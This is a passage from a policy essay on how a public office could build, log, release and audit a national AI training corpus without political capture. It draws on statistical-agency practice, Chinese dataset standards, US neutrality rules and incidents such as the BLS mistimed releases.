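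The designers then need a list to draw from, such as a register of addresses. For a corpus, the list would name inspectorates, courts, broadcasters and publishers. Many countries require publishers to deposit a copy of each book and newspaper with the national library, so the library's catalogue could supply much of the list. A minister would find it hard to remove a newspaper from a catalogue that librarians keep for other reasons.

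Once the office has a list of the documents that exist, it can calculate coverage, the share of those documents that it holds. If the inspectorate's register shows 30,000 completed reports and the corpus has none of them, coverage is zero, and anyone can see the problem without a theory of balance. A corpus office should frame as many of its rules as it can in terms of completeness, because it can measure completeness against a true count, whereas no true value exists for the right mix of inspectors' reports and press releases.

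Fixed classifications matter because an office that can move documents from "inspection report" to "internal correspondence" can empty a category without deleting anything. Statistical agencies publish their lists of occupations and industries with definitions and borderline cases, and change the lists rarely and on announced dates. A corpus office would need a similar handbook for document types and another for subjects.

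The office should also settle its rules before anyone sees their political effect. A curator who knows that one wording of a rule leaves 60 percent of the text favourable to the government and another leaves 69 percent can choose the wording by its result. Statistical agencies limit this temptation by publishing their methods before their figures. The office will still need to do some testing, since an untested filter might throw out half the national archive. But the people who tune a filter could check only whether it does its job, such as catching garbled text, while a separate team measures its political effect and compares it with a limit the office announced beforehand.

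Public consultation can catch errors that neither team would notice. If the office circulated the draft rule above, a mineworkers' union might point out that "completed" leaves out inspections that the ministry stopped halfway. Consultation takes time, but China's National Data Administration accepted comments on its draft 2026 dataset plan only from 15 to 22 April, according to the *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Well-organised groups also tend to dominate consultations, and a ministry could urge its contractors to write in. The office should therefore publish a reasoned answer to each argument instead of deciding by the number of letters on each side.

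Zheng and Yang (2026), two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, would go further than consultation. In *人工智能就绪的公共语料库* ("AI-ready public corpora"), they propose judging a public corpus by its openness, inclusiveness, joint creation and legitimacy, alongside technical qualities such as whether a model can train on the text. Outsiders could check openness and joint creation without knowing the right mix of documents, so these tests are useful where no true value exists. Legitimacy is harder to check, and a government could easily claim it.

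### Poverty lines and ethnic groups

The contrast with official statistics is less sharp than the unemployment example suggests, because many statistical definitions also contain value judgements. The European Union draws its main poverty line at 60 percent of the median income, while the OECD commonly uses 50 percent, and no measurement could show which line is right. In a village of five households with incomes of €10,000, €16,000, €30,000, €40,000 and €60,000, the median is €30,000. Two households are poor under the 60 percent line of €18,000, but only one is under the 50 percent line of €15,000.

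Ethnic categories are even more contentious. The 2021 census of England and Wales offered 19, while the French census does not ask about ethnicity. In 2024 the US government added "Middle Eastern or North African" to its standard list, after inviting comments on a draft. People may answer such a question accurately and still be limited to categories that someone else chose.

Agencies leave these disputes open and publish the definition they used beside each figure. They keep the definition fixed between announced revisions and recalculate earlier years when it changes, so that nobody mistakes the change for a trend. They also publish rival measures together. Britain's annual poverty figures, for example, compare incomes with the current median and with a fixed past standard, each before and after housing costs. If a minister quotes only the most flattering of these four rates, an opponent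 can quote another from the same release.

A corpus office could copy most of this practice, including the rival measures. But while a reader can look at four poverty rates at once, a developer usually trains a model on a single mixture of documents, so somebody has to choose the mixture.

### Four standards of balance

Suppose the government proposes to ban strikes in the mines, and the office finds 10,000 documents that take a side. Of these, 7,000 support the ban, many of them from mining companies and the ministry. In a poll, 40 percent of adults support it. A panel of labour economists and historians picks out the 2,000 best-informed documents, and 1,100 of those support it. Depending on the standard of balance the office adopts, the share of supporting text in the corpus could be 70 percent, to match the documents found, 40 percent, to match the poll, or 55 percent, to match the panel's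 selection.

| Standard | Text supporting the ban | Argument for the standard | How officials could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to publication | 70% | It needs the fewest judgements by curators | The ministry issues 5,000 more press releases, raising the share to 80% |
| Proportional to population | 40% | It gives weight to people who rarely publish | They word the poll question to get the share they want |
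| Expert judgement | 55% | It rewards evidence over volume | The minister chooses the experts |
| Equal space for rival views | 50% | It protects minorities and is easy to check | They divide their own side into two "views" |

The last kind of abuse is easy. If officials persuade the office that the debate has three sides (ban all strikes, ban strikes in winter, ban none) and each side gets a third of the space, two-thirds of the text will support some kind of ban. Equal space is also a bad standard for questions of fact. Coal dust causes lung disease, and a corpus that gave half its space to people who deny this would make the models trained on it less accurate.

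Matching the population's views, though it sounds democratic, would require a poll on every disputed subject, and on most subjects many people have no opinion. A religious minority of 2 percent would get 2 percent of the text about its own beliefs. Experts can tell a careful study from a pamphlet, but on a question such as the right to strike, their expertise can't settle the part of the dispute that is about values.

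Proportional publication has a different weakness, because publishing takes money and permission. A government could close a critical newspaper, or critics might voluntarily withhold their text, for example by blocking the crawlers that gather web text. In either case, the share of text supporting the government would rise even though nobody had changed their mind.

Any standard other than publication also requires the office to reweight what it finds. To reduce the share of supporting documents from 70 percent to 40, it could count each opposing document 3.5 times, since 7,000 / (7,000 + 3.5 × 3,000) = 0.4, or discard 5,000 of the 7,000 supporting documents. Repetition makes a model more likely to memorise text word for word, and discarding documents wastes material. Both methods also require a curator to decide which side every document takes, but some documents, such as accident reports,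 may not take a side.

For these reasons publication is probably the best starting point, with a ceiling on the share of text that any one publisher may supply on a subject. This would limit the effect of 5,000 extra press releases. The office would have to compare wording as well as publishers' names, because official phrases spread to sites that the government does not run. Questions of fact need a separate rule, under which the office looks for the best evidence rather than trying to balance opinions.

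The office could also publish the shares under all four standards, as Britain does with its poverty figures, and label every document so that developers can build a different mixture. This is as close as a corpus office can come to not deciding which composition is correct, but it would still be deciding for developers in a hurry, who will take the default.

### A filter that removes more criticism than praise

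Quality filtering can later undermine rules about balance, even though it looks purely technical. Before training, developers usually pass text through a filter, often a small model trained to recognise examples of "good" text. The model scores every document and discards those below a threshold. If an office used ministry reports as its good examples, the filter would tend to give higher scores to documents that read like them.

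Suppose an office holds 1,000,000 documents about government policy, and its filter keeps 90 percent of the favourable ones and 60 percent of the critical ones.

| | Favourable | Critical | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 600,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| After the filter | 540,000 | 240,000 | 780,000 |
| Rejection rate | 10% | 40% | 22% |
| Share of the filtered text | 69.2% | 30.8% | 100% |

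The favourable share has risen from 60 to 69.2 percent, although nobody has added or altered a document. In general, if favourable documents start with a share s, and the filter keeps a fraction a of them and a fraction b of the others, their new share is

s′ = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

The shift depends on the ratio of a to b, so a strict filter does no political harm if it is equally strict with everyone. The effect also compounds when a corpus goes through several filters, as large corpora often do. A second filter with the same rates would raise the favourable share to 77.1 percent.

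If an office reported only its overall rejection rate of 22 percent, nobody would have reason to worry. If it published separate rates for favourable and critical documents, any journalist could see the gap between 10 and 40 percent. The office must fix the categories in advance, or it could hide the gap by reporting rates by file format or document length instead. The people who label documents as favourable or critical should also work separately from those who build the filter.

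A gap in rejection rates does not prove that anyone intended it. Half the critical documents might be old union leaflets, scanned so badly that the filter keeps only 30 percent of them. If it keeps 90 percent of typed documents, both critical and favourable, the critical documents would still have an average survival rate of 60 percent. Comparing the rates separately for scanned and typed text would clear the filter's designers of political motives. But the favourable share would still be 69.2 percent, so the office should rescan the leaflets instead of accepting the result.

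### How Chinese standards define quality

Rejection rates expose a political slant only if the rules do not require one. Chinese standards include political conformity in their definition of good data, so an office following them could openly report rejecting 40 percent of documents critical of the government and cite the rule that required it.

In August 2025 a Chinese national committee on data standards issued technical standards for "high-quality datasets". Hoffman reports that they assess quality on five dimensions: "large" scale, "robust" security, "correct" viewpoint, "good" results and "wide" application. They also prohibit "content that violates socialist core values". These values are the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. The same clause bars discriminatory content and infringements of other people's rights, which many democracies would also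 exclude.

Companion guidelines on building datasets appeared in the same month. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, six organisations compiled them under the National Data Administration's guidance, including the State Information Center and a centre belonging to the state planning commission. So bodies close to the policies that the datasets serve helped explain how to make good data. Local governments can then turn such standards into obligations. The Shanghai Data Bureau's *上海市数据局关于征集2025年上海市高质量数据集先行先试项目的通知* (2025), a call for pilot projects, requires every project to try out the dataset standards.

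A second group of standards applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public. The main one is GB/T 45654, whose English title is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), and it took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but regulators use it when they register AI services that could shape public opinion, so companies have good reason to comply.

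The standard lists 31 risks, 29 of which define "illegal and unhealthy" training data. These include privacy violations, incitement to terrorism, and discrimination by age or sex, but also subverting state power, undermining social stability and "harming the national image". False information is listed separately, which implies that true statements can also harm the national image, as an accurate report on a mining disaster might.

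The company must first test a sample from each source, such as a web domain or a data supplier. If more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or unhealthy, the company may not collect anything from that source. Suppose a regional newspaper has published 2,000 articles, and an assessor decides that 120 of them, all about mine accidents, harm the national image. That is 6 percent, so the company may not collect the other 1,880 either, whereas a ministry's website would pass the same test easily.

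The company then has to filter everything it has collected, using keywords, classification models or human checks, before samples of what remains are tested. The standard's reference methods call for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight political and security risks, updated at least once a week. The public cannot examine an inclusion rule in advance if it changes every week.

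A company also cannot satisfy the standard by making its model avoid politics. It needs at least 500 test questions that the model should not refuse, covering China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The model has learned how to answer these questions from text that has passed the filters.

The standard also requires companies that use foreign data to combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. CSET's translators note that the Chinese word for "foreign" also covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The standard gives no figure for a reasonable mix, so a regulator could decide what counts as reasonable after seeing the result.

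The other rule comes from GB/T 45652, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025). It requires several sources for each type of data, such as text in one language, and each source must supply at least 1 percent of that type. If every website counts as a source, a company can use no more than 100 of them for Chinese text. The rule would then exclude small publishers without limiting large ones, the reverse of the ceiling suggested above. But a later passage refers to each "kind" of source, which might mean websites as a whole and would make the rule harmless.

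GB/T 45652 also covers post-training. When companies align a model, which means training it to behave acceptably, they must use data that accords with "human values or ethics". The standard does not define those values, and checking the data against them is optional.

Some of these rules would suit a corpus office anywhere. GB/T 45654 forbids one person from both labeling data and reviewing the labels in the same task, and GB/T 45652 requires companies to record what each filter did. Because of the second rule, companies should already have some of the figures needed for a table of rejection rates, though the standard does not require them to publish those figures or break them down by political stance.

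CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) says it is uncertain how closely companies follow the standards, given their rush to release new models, and adds that the standards body has become less transparent. The authorities issued GB/T 45654 in April 2025 but did not put it online until the end of June. Chinese models answer favourably about China, as audits of DeepSeek have found, but those audits cannot separate the effect of the standards from the effect of training on censored web text.

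### American rules on neutrality

The US government has also put a political test into an official definition, but the test applies to models that federal agencies buy. In July 2025 President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), an Office of Management and Budget memo of 11 December, tells agencies how to apply them.

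The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires a language model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That exception is sensible because it allows an openly conservative or socialist chatbot and limits the ban to hidden slant.

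It is hard to decide what counts as ideology. The order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the biases federal models should not contain, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's note to clients. The order's supporters see this as removing a slant that developers had introduced. But a later president could name free-market economics or religious tradition with equal authority, and the memo gives agencies no definition of "ideological dogma" to apply evenly.

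The consequences are much narrower than in China. Agencies must write the principles into new contracts, and a supplier that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. It may still sell the same model to everyone else. The memo expressly excludes AI use outside the government, and it will expire on 11 December 2027 unless the office's director extends it.

Enforcement also depends heavily on suppliers. Agencies must ask for basic documents, such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model, its training or its data. They may ask for more, including the results of bias tests and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. Those changes could reveal that a model was adapted to the Chinese standards. Hickok (2026), writing for the website Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for scrutinising existing contracts weakly.

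Neither principle would protect a training corpus. Under the memo, a federal agency that builds its own language model is expected to document the training, but these provisions would not cover an agency that only published a corpus. Withdrawing the mine inspectors' reports would not violate either principle. A developer who downloaded the remaining text would not have intentionally encoded anything, and the model could hardly acknowledge gaps in its information if nothing in the training data showed that the reports had existed.

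### Why survey answers should stay out

The corpus office should refuse the household diaries, descriptions of jobs and written comments on health that statistical agencies hold, even though a complete list of a government's text would include them. They contain large amounts of ordinary language, which developers would value, especially in languages with little published text. But people supplied them on the promise that the agency would use them only for statistics. Eustat, the Basque statistical office, lists confidentiality among the institutional conditions that affect an agency's credibility.

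US law leaves some room for AI. Its definition of a statistical purpose, as the Office of Management and Budget quotes it, includes developing methods and "information resources" that support the analysis of groups. An agency could plausibly use this clause to justify training an internal model that sorts job descriptions into occupations, but not to justify a public corpus, since developers would train chatbots, sales tools and anything else on the answers.

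Removing names would not solve the problem. The promise limits what the answers can be used for, so training a chatbot on even a perfectly anonymous answer would break it. Free text is also hard to make anonymous. A sentence like "I am the only dentist on the island" identifies its writer without a name. Models can reproduce passages from their training data, and an agency cannot take back a file that developers have already copied.

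Consent is a partial solution. The Chinese standard GB/T 45654 requires companies to get consent before training on personal information, and separate consent for sensitive information. A statistical agency could likewise ask new respondents whether it may pass their comments to a corpus office. Some would agree, but the question might lead others to doubt the original promise and stop answering. A survey designed only for the corpus, under a different name, would carry less risk.

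The limit should be precise, because a ministry with something to hide could use a vague one to call its documents confidential. The corpus rule could exclude individual answers that an agency collected under a promise to use them only for statistics, while admitting the agency's published tables, reports and descriptions of methods. The rule would not exclude the mine inspectors' reports, because the inspectors wrote them to enforce safety law. If a miner gave evidence in confidence, the office could cut that passage and keep the rest of the report.

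## Recording sources, changes and releases

When a corpus office cuts a miner's confidential evidence from an inspection report, later readers need a record of the cut and the reason for it. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the missing passage identified a witness or blamed a minister. This record is part of the document's provenance, which covers where the document came from and every change made to it since. Statistical offices keep similar records, though usually for a whole survey rather than for each questionnaire.

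### One inspection report, from arrival to release

Many statistical offices organise their work around a shared model of its stages. The current version is the *Generic Statistical Business Process Model Version 5.2* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its eight phases run from identifying users' needs, through design, collection and processing, to release and evaluation. Offices outside Europe also use the model, including the National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda. Some offices fill in part of a standard quality report during each phase, while staff still remember the work. A corpus office could fill in a report on each document in the same way.

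Suppose an inspector completed a report in March 2019 on a roof collapse that killed two miners. When the report reaches the corpus office, a curator gives it a permanent number and records its source, its date, the day it arrived, the licence under which developers may use it, and who proposed it. If the mining ministry refuses to hand the report over, the curator should still create an entry, with the ministry's reason in place of the text. Otherwise, a ministry could keep documents out of the corpus with no record that it had done so. Survey offices similarly publish how many households refused to take part.

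The curator then records which inclusion rule admits the report and which version of the rule was in force. Software adds the report's score on each quality filter. If a filter rejects the report, the report's number stays in the catalogue with the score and the threshold, so that anyone can calculate rejection rates later.

Next, an editor converts the scanned pages to text and masks the names of the dead men and the witnesses. The record should include the original wording (in a closed file), the new wording, the editor's position and the reason for the change. It must also cover changes to labels and descriptions, because US agencies silently edited those in their health datasets.

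The office also sets a weight, which is the number of times it counts the report in its recommended mixture. A change of weight needs its own entry because it alters the mixture without changing any file. Finally, the record lists each release of the corpus that contains the report.

The Office of Management and Budget's Trust Regulation already requires American statistical agencies to publish the methods behind their figures, indicators of quality, known limitations, sources where feasible, and any errors they discover after release. For a corpus, a known limitation might be that the inspectorate lost its reports from 2008 in a flood. The regulation also calls for reproducible methods as far as confidentiality allows. A corpus office could meet that standard more fully than a census bureau can, because another team with the same raw files, rules and software should be able to build the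 same corpus.

### A ministry asks for a removal

Suppose that in May 2027 the mining ministry asks the office to delete the roof-collapse report and 411 others. The log entry for that report might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Log number and date | 2027-0318, 21 May 2027 |
| Document | Inspection report 2019-0387, roof collapse, March 2019 |
| Who asked | Head of communications, Ministry of Mines, 4 May 2027 (letter attached) |
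| Request | Permanent removal of this report and 411 others |
| Ministry's reason | Confidentiality |
| Decision | Remove this report until the mine manager's trial ends; keep the other 411, whose names the office has already masked |
| Legal ground | Risk to a pending trial |
| Who decided | Head of the corpus office |
| Effect on coverage | From 30,000 to 29,999 of the 30,000 reports on the inspectorate's register |
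| First release affected | Version 2027.2, 1 June 2027 |
| Next review | 1 December 2027 |
| Fingerprint of the removed file | 9f3c…e71a |

The entry records the ministry's reason separately from the ground the office accepted, so a reader can see that confidentiality did not justify the removal. It also shows that the request came from the ministry's publicity staff and covered 412 reports. A log of only successful removals would omit that attempt. The review date prevents a temporary removal from becoming permanent just because people forgot about it. The last row holds a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the file, which would help in any later dispute over what the office had removed.

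The reason recorded for a change has to be specific to be useful. On 27 August 2026 a British government body revised its policy on revising statistics, the *Statement of compliance with the code of practice for statistics* (2026). The accompanying note gave the reason as "Updated to reflect changes since 2020" and mentioned the removal of an old PDF. Readers who wanted to know what had changed had to compare the versions, which an outside website does for British government pages. Nothing suggests that the revision was improper, but a corpus office could record the loss of 30,000 reports with an equally vague note.

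Keeping full records takes time, but software can fill in most of the fields. One entry can cover a change to 10,000 documents if it lists every document's number. Without that list, an official could slip one embarrassing report into a large batch of duplicates.

### Announcing releases and revisions

Under the Trust Regulation, a US statistical agency must publish the dates of each year's regular releases before the year begins. It may change a date only for special, unforeseen circumstances, and must then explain the change in detail. In Britain, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Short guide to code of practice standard three* similarly suggests publishing a 12-month calendar and announcing the exact date and time of each release four weeks ahead.

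A corpus office could announce four releases a year, each with a closing date for new documents. If an inquiry report criticising the government arrived in February, before the closing date for the June release, the office would have to explain why the release left it out. A government that wanted to hold the report back until after an autumn election would have to do so publicly.

British statistical bodies must also publish a policy that distinguishes scheduled revisions from unscheduled corrections. They make a revision when, for example, more employers have answered a survey, and a correction when somebody finds a mistake. The Office for Statistics Regulation expects them to release both openly and to be clear about the nature and scale of the change.

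In a corpus, a new filter would be a scheduled revision. The office could announce it three months ahead and publish the make-up of the corpus under both the old and new filters. A correction would be urgent. For example, if an editor had left a witness's name unmasked, the office would have to withdraw the file that day. Officials who wanted a document removed quickly would try to use the urgent route, so the law should limit it to a few grounds, such as danger to a person or a court order. The office should also keep old versions available, except for passages it has had to withdraw, so that outsiders can compare them.

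### Mistimed releases at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

In 2024, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) twice released important data at the wrong time, even though it had a calendar, a firewall and written procedures. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's June 2026 audit, *BLS Reduced Risk of Improper Disclosure of Essential Economic Information*, traces each failure step by step.

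On 15 May 2024 the bureau was due to publish consumer prices at 8:30 a.m. A contractor started moving files towards the public server at 7:58 instead of 8:00. A safeguard against automatic copying took effect only at 8:00, so the software began copying the price tables at once. The firewall had blocked the usual route to the public server, but the bureau had recently replaced its copying software, and the new program switched to another route, which the staff did not know it could do. The tables were online at 7:59, and users of 72 internet service providers reached them before 8:30.

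A specialist noticed the problem at 8:19, but the commissioner did not hear of it until about 8:55, after the official release. Testers had checked that the new software worked when people followed the procedure, but nobody had checked what would happen if someone started early.

On 21 August the bureau instead released a closely watched revision of job figures late, at 10:34 rather than 10:00. Staff had added one file by hand with the previous day's timestamp, and a safeguard blocked it because nobody had modified it in the past 90 minutes. A second safeguard blocked the related web files until 10:05. The bureau had rehearsed a late release the day before. During the delay, staff read the figures out or emailed them to people who asked, because their office had an informal rule that they could share figures once the scheduled time had passed.

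The audit also covers emails from early 2024 in which an employee explained changes in price methods to as many as 50 outsiders, some from banks and trading firms, before the bureau told the public. One explanation was wrong. The inspectors found no evidence that the recipients gained an advantage.

In *Report on Procedures and Practices*, Swirsky, Arora and colleagues (2024) attributed all three incidents to human error and said a lack of money had held back the bureau's technology. The bureau's own inquiry had found no dishonest motive. Most members of Swirsky's team were government officials, but the inspectors' later account, which includes timestamps and firewall rules, also points to accidents.

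The bureau could not show that managers had properly approved the new software, partly because it had lost the version history during staff changes. Such a loss would matter especially for a corpus. If a corpus office lost 30,000 inspection reports while moving to a new server, critics would suspect the mining ministry, and without a log the office could not prove them wrong. An official who had deleted the reports on purpose could also blame the move. The software should therefore write the log automatically and block any change that lacks an entry. Testers should also try to break the rules, for example by deleting a file without giving a reason.

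### Who may see a release early

Pre-release access is permission for named officials to see an output before the public does. Until 2017, British ministers and their advisers could see figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) a day ahead. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, found that 10 or 11 people had early access to the GDP figures between 2006 and 2009, and about 50 by 2015.

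They then looked for signs of leaks in the price of the pound against the dollar. Only unexpected news should move a price, so they measured the surprise in each announcement:

surprise = (A − E) / σ

Here A is the published figure, E is the median forecast by professional economists, and σ is the standard deviation of past surprises. If nobody has the figure early, the price should not move in the direction of the surprise before publication. For three ONS announcements (consumer prices, industrial production and retail sales), the price began moving in that direction about half an hour before the release, and this early movement made up about 42 percent of the total.

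The ONS ended routine early access on 1 July 2017. The market then moved less before releases and more at the moment of release. Skilled forecasters could have caused some of the early trading, but they would have carried on after July 2017. Comparing the two periods cannot rule out every other change in the market as the cause or identify who leaked, but it is good evidence that traders had been getting information through early access.

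The Office for National Statistics still grants exceptions and lists each one on a public page. It listed eight for 2025, three of them for the Bank of England, which sets interest rates. The others covered subjects such as crime and migration.

Other departments still allow pre-release access. A *Pre-release access list* (April 2026) lets 13 people in the Prime Minister's Office, including a political adviser and the chief press officer, see figures 24 hours before publication. The government rejected an independent review's recommendation that everyone follow the ONS, arguing that departments need time for a "considered policy and media response" (Cabinet Office, *Government Response to the independent review of the UK Statistics Authority*, 2024). The Royal Statistical Society (2026) objects that the public then receives the figures together with a prepared press line. When the society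 wrote to ministers again in August 2026, it still did not know the outcome of an internal review the government had promised.

In Scotland, officials can see some statistics five working days early. The *Pre-release Access to Official Statistics (Scotland) Act 2021* phased out early access to a few economic figures, cutting it first to one working day, then to four hours, then to none. Some of the officials interviewed for the Scottish Government's *Review of pre-release access in Scotland* defended the long period as a sign that statisticians trust their colleagues. But in three surveys between 2014 and 2018, the review reports, about seven in ten people wanted everyone to get official statistics at the same time. One statistician described having to refuse policy and press staff early access every month, probably partly because the rules differ between publications, and a single rule for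 every release would be easier to defend.

The evidence from currency markets does not apply to a corpus, since few people would trade on its contents. But early access could do more harm to a corpus than to a statistic, because an official who sees the finished corpus a week early has time to search it for embarrassing documents and press for their removal before any outsider has a copy. A minister who sees an unemployment rate a day early can prepare a speech but cannot change the rate if the agency is independent. The argument for briefing ministers early is also weaker for a corpus, because reporters are unlikely to question them about it on the morning it appears.

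A corpus law could therefore ban early access for anyone who makes policy or handles publicity, and allow the office to give it only to the people it needs for testing. The office should publish those people's job titles. DSIT, the British department that runs the National Data Library, already does this for everyone who sees its statistics early, so it would not need a new procedure. Developers should all get the corpus at the same time, as the Trust Regulation requires for users of statistics, because a company that got it a month early would have a commercial advantage and a reason to please the office.

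Journalists have a better claim than ministers to early access, since they may need time to understand a complicated release. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) used to brief news agencies under secure conditions shortly before publication, but stopped in 2020. In a 2025 letter to its regulator, *Release Arrangements for Economic Statistics*, the ONS promised to consider reviving these briefings in a review due by the end of 2026.

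### What AI developers document

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that the makers of every dataset answer a standard set of questions about why they built it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and who will maintain it. A datasheet gives developers a quick overview that a log of a million entries cannot. But it describes the collection as a whole, so it may not show that particular documents have been removed. For example, a datasheet that listed "government documents on mine safety" would remain accurate after the inspectors' reports disappeared.

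The European Union requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission released in July 2025. Companies must name the large public datasets they used, describe other kinds of sources, and list the top 10 percent of web domains by volume of text supplied, with a lower requirement for small firms. If a company trained a model on a large national corpus, its summary should name the corpus, which would help anyone trying to trace a slant in the model to its source.

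The template does not require a list of individual documents, and it applies to companies that offer models, so it would not cover a corpus office that only published text. A corpus office needs a short datasheet for newcomers, totals by source, and a log of individual changes for anyone who wants to investigate.

### What a fingerprint proves

An office could still alter both a document and its log entry. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, makes such an edit detectable. Software calculates this fixed-length code from the contents of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 64 characters, whatever the file's length, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code. SHA-256 is also designed to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same code.

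An office with a million documents does not have to publish a million codes in a newspaper. It can join the fingerprints in pairs, take the fingerprint of each pair, and repeat until one is left:

parent = H(left, right)

H is the fingerprint function. Each round halves the number of codes, so 20 rounds are enough for a million documents (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). The final code depends on every document. A reader who has the roof-collapse report and 20 of the other codes can confirm that the report belongs to that release without downloading the other documents.

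The office can protect its log in a similar way by including the previous entry's fingerprint in each new one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If an official rewrites entry 318, its fingerprint and every later one change. The official could recalculate them all to hide the change, so the office should deposit the latest fingerprint in places it does not control, such as the national library, a newspaper and a few foreign statistical offices. It should use several depositories because it could otherwise show different logs to different people.

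A matching fingerprint proves only that a file is identical to the one the office had when it published the code, not that the file is true, the inclusion rule was fair or the corpus is complete. If the ministry rewrote the roof-collapse report before handing it over, the false version would get a valid fingerprint, and if it never handed the report over, there would be nothing to check. A mismatch shows that something changed, but not what, who changed it or why. Outsiders would need an old copy of the file to see the edit.

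### When a full record serves control

Provenance records do not always protect a corpus from political capture, even though good ones would have made the mining ministry's quiet withdrawal public. Hoffman reports that China's data exchanges, which are state-supervised marketplaces, are designed to log transactions, verify participants and keep audit trails. The Data Security Law of 2021 obliges the exchanges to provide data to the police and state security services on demand. Those records could expose fraud by a supplier, but they could also help officials find out who supplied a document that embarrassed them.

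How a record can be used depends mainly on who may read it and whom it describes. A public log of what ministries asked for lets citizens monitor officials, while a closed log of who supplied and downloaded documents lets the government monitor the public. A corpus office has no need to know who read the roof-collapse report, for example. It should therefore publish nearly everything about its own actions and those of other public bodies, and collect as little as possible about everyone else.

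These two aims can conflict. If an inspector gave the office a report that the ministry had withheld, recording who proposed it would identify the inspector to an angry employer. Leaving the field blank would make it easier for someone to plant a forgery. The office could check the report's number and date against the inspectorate's register, record only that a public employee had supplied it, and destroy the name. That would reduce the risk of forgery, but a forger might know the register too.

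An open log cannot stop a government from removing data for political reasons when its published rules require it to, as the Chinese standards do. Even if officials logged a removal accurately, readers would need courts, a free press or an opposition to do anything about it. Provenance records make political control harder to hide, which is valuable where exposure would hurt the government politically but much less so elsewhere.

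### Checking what must stay closed

Some of the corpus cannot be public. Inspection reports contain medical details about injured miners, and publishers may license books for training on condition that the office does not post them online. A ministry could abuse this exception, so each withheld document should have a public entry with its number, type, date, length, fingerprint and the reason for withholding it.

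The fingerprint of a short text can reveal its contents. If a closed note consisted only of a witness's name, and 500 people worked at the mine, anyone could calculate the fingerprint of each of the 500 names and see which one matched. The office can prevent this by adding a long random string to each closed file before calculating its fingerprint, and keeping the string secret.

Statistical agencies let approved researchers work with confidential records in secure facilities, where staff check that researchers take out nothing identifying. The Trust Regulation requires agencies to apply their access rules consistently. A corpus office would need the same duty, or it could admit only friendly researchers. The outside regulator, rather than the office, should decide which researchers get access.

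A visiting researcher could pick closed documents at random from the public list, compare each fingerprint with the published one to make sure the office had not swapped the file, and judge whether the stated ground was valid. If a fraction p of the closed documents should be open, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one of them is approximately

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the closed documents were closed wrongly, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But if officials had hidden only 30 documents among 10,000, the chance would be about one in six. Researchers should also read every document that the office closed at a ministry's request, which they could find through the log. They could publish how many closures they thought unjustified without revealing any of the text. For licensed books, the office would have to secure the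 researchers' right to read the text when it signs the licence, because a publisher has little reason to grant it afterwards.

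## Auditing the corpus and a model trained on it

Researchers who visit a corpus office can judge whether it closed particular documents for good reasons. It takes more work to find out whether the whole corpus has shifted in the government's favour since the last release, and whether the shift is large enough to change a model's answers. This requires regular audits by someone with a legal right to see the office's files and no stake in the result.

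### Who appoints the auditor

Eurostat organises peer reviews of Europe's national statistical offices. In the latest round, between 2021 and 2023, it sent each country a small team of experts, mostly from outside that country. The office under review first filled in a long questionnaire about its compliance with the European Code. The team then interviewed its staff and the people who use its figures, and wrote a report with recommendations. Eurostat publishes these reports and checks each year whether the office has made the improvements it promised. It cannot fine an office for breaching the Code. The EU's power to fine euro countries for misreporting statistics covers only deficit and debt figures. It used this power in 2015, when it fined Spain €18.9 million over misreported health spending in Valencia.

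Peer reviewers know the work, and the government under review does not choose them, but they may go easy on colleagues who will one day review their own office. A corpus office would also have trouble finding peer reviewers, because few such offices exist and they have no common code of practice.

Britain's regulator is permanent and uses its own staff, but it can still fall behind. The 2026/27 plan in the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) includes a new way of deciding which "older, unreviewed statistics" to look at first, an automated checklist, and tools for agencies to evaluate themselves. The checklist and tools would save time, but an agency under political pressure can't be relied on to judge its own independence.

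The United States gives this job to inspectors general, who audit and investigate departments from the inside. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), a department's head generally cannot block their audits, and they report to Congress as well as to the department. The Trust Regulation requires them to review whether each statistical agency and its department comply with it, and whether the agency has enough resources. Thirteen of the 16 agencies are in Cabinet departments, where the president appoints inspectors general with the Senate's consent and can remove them.

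The regulation sets 10 December 2026 as the earliest date for these reviews. After that, the Office of Management and Budget requires at least one every three years, so an inspector can apparently delay the first until December 2029, after the current presidential term. A council chaired by the US chief statistician can request a review at any time, and the inspector must answer within 30 days but may refuse. There is no sign that the council requested one after the Commerce Department restricted its bureaus' privacy methods in June.

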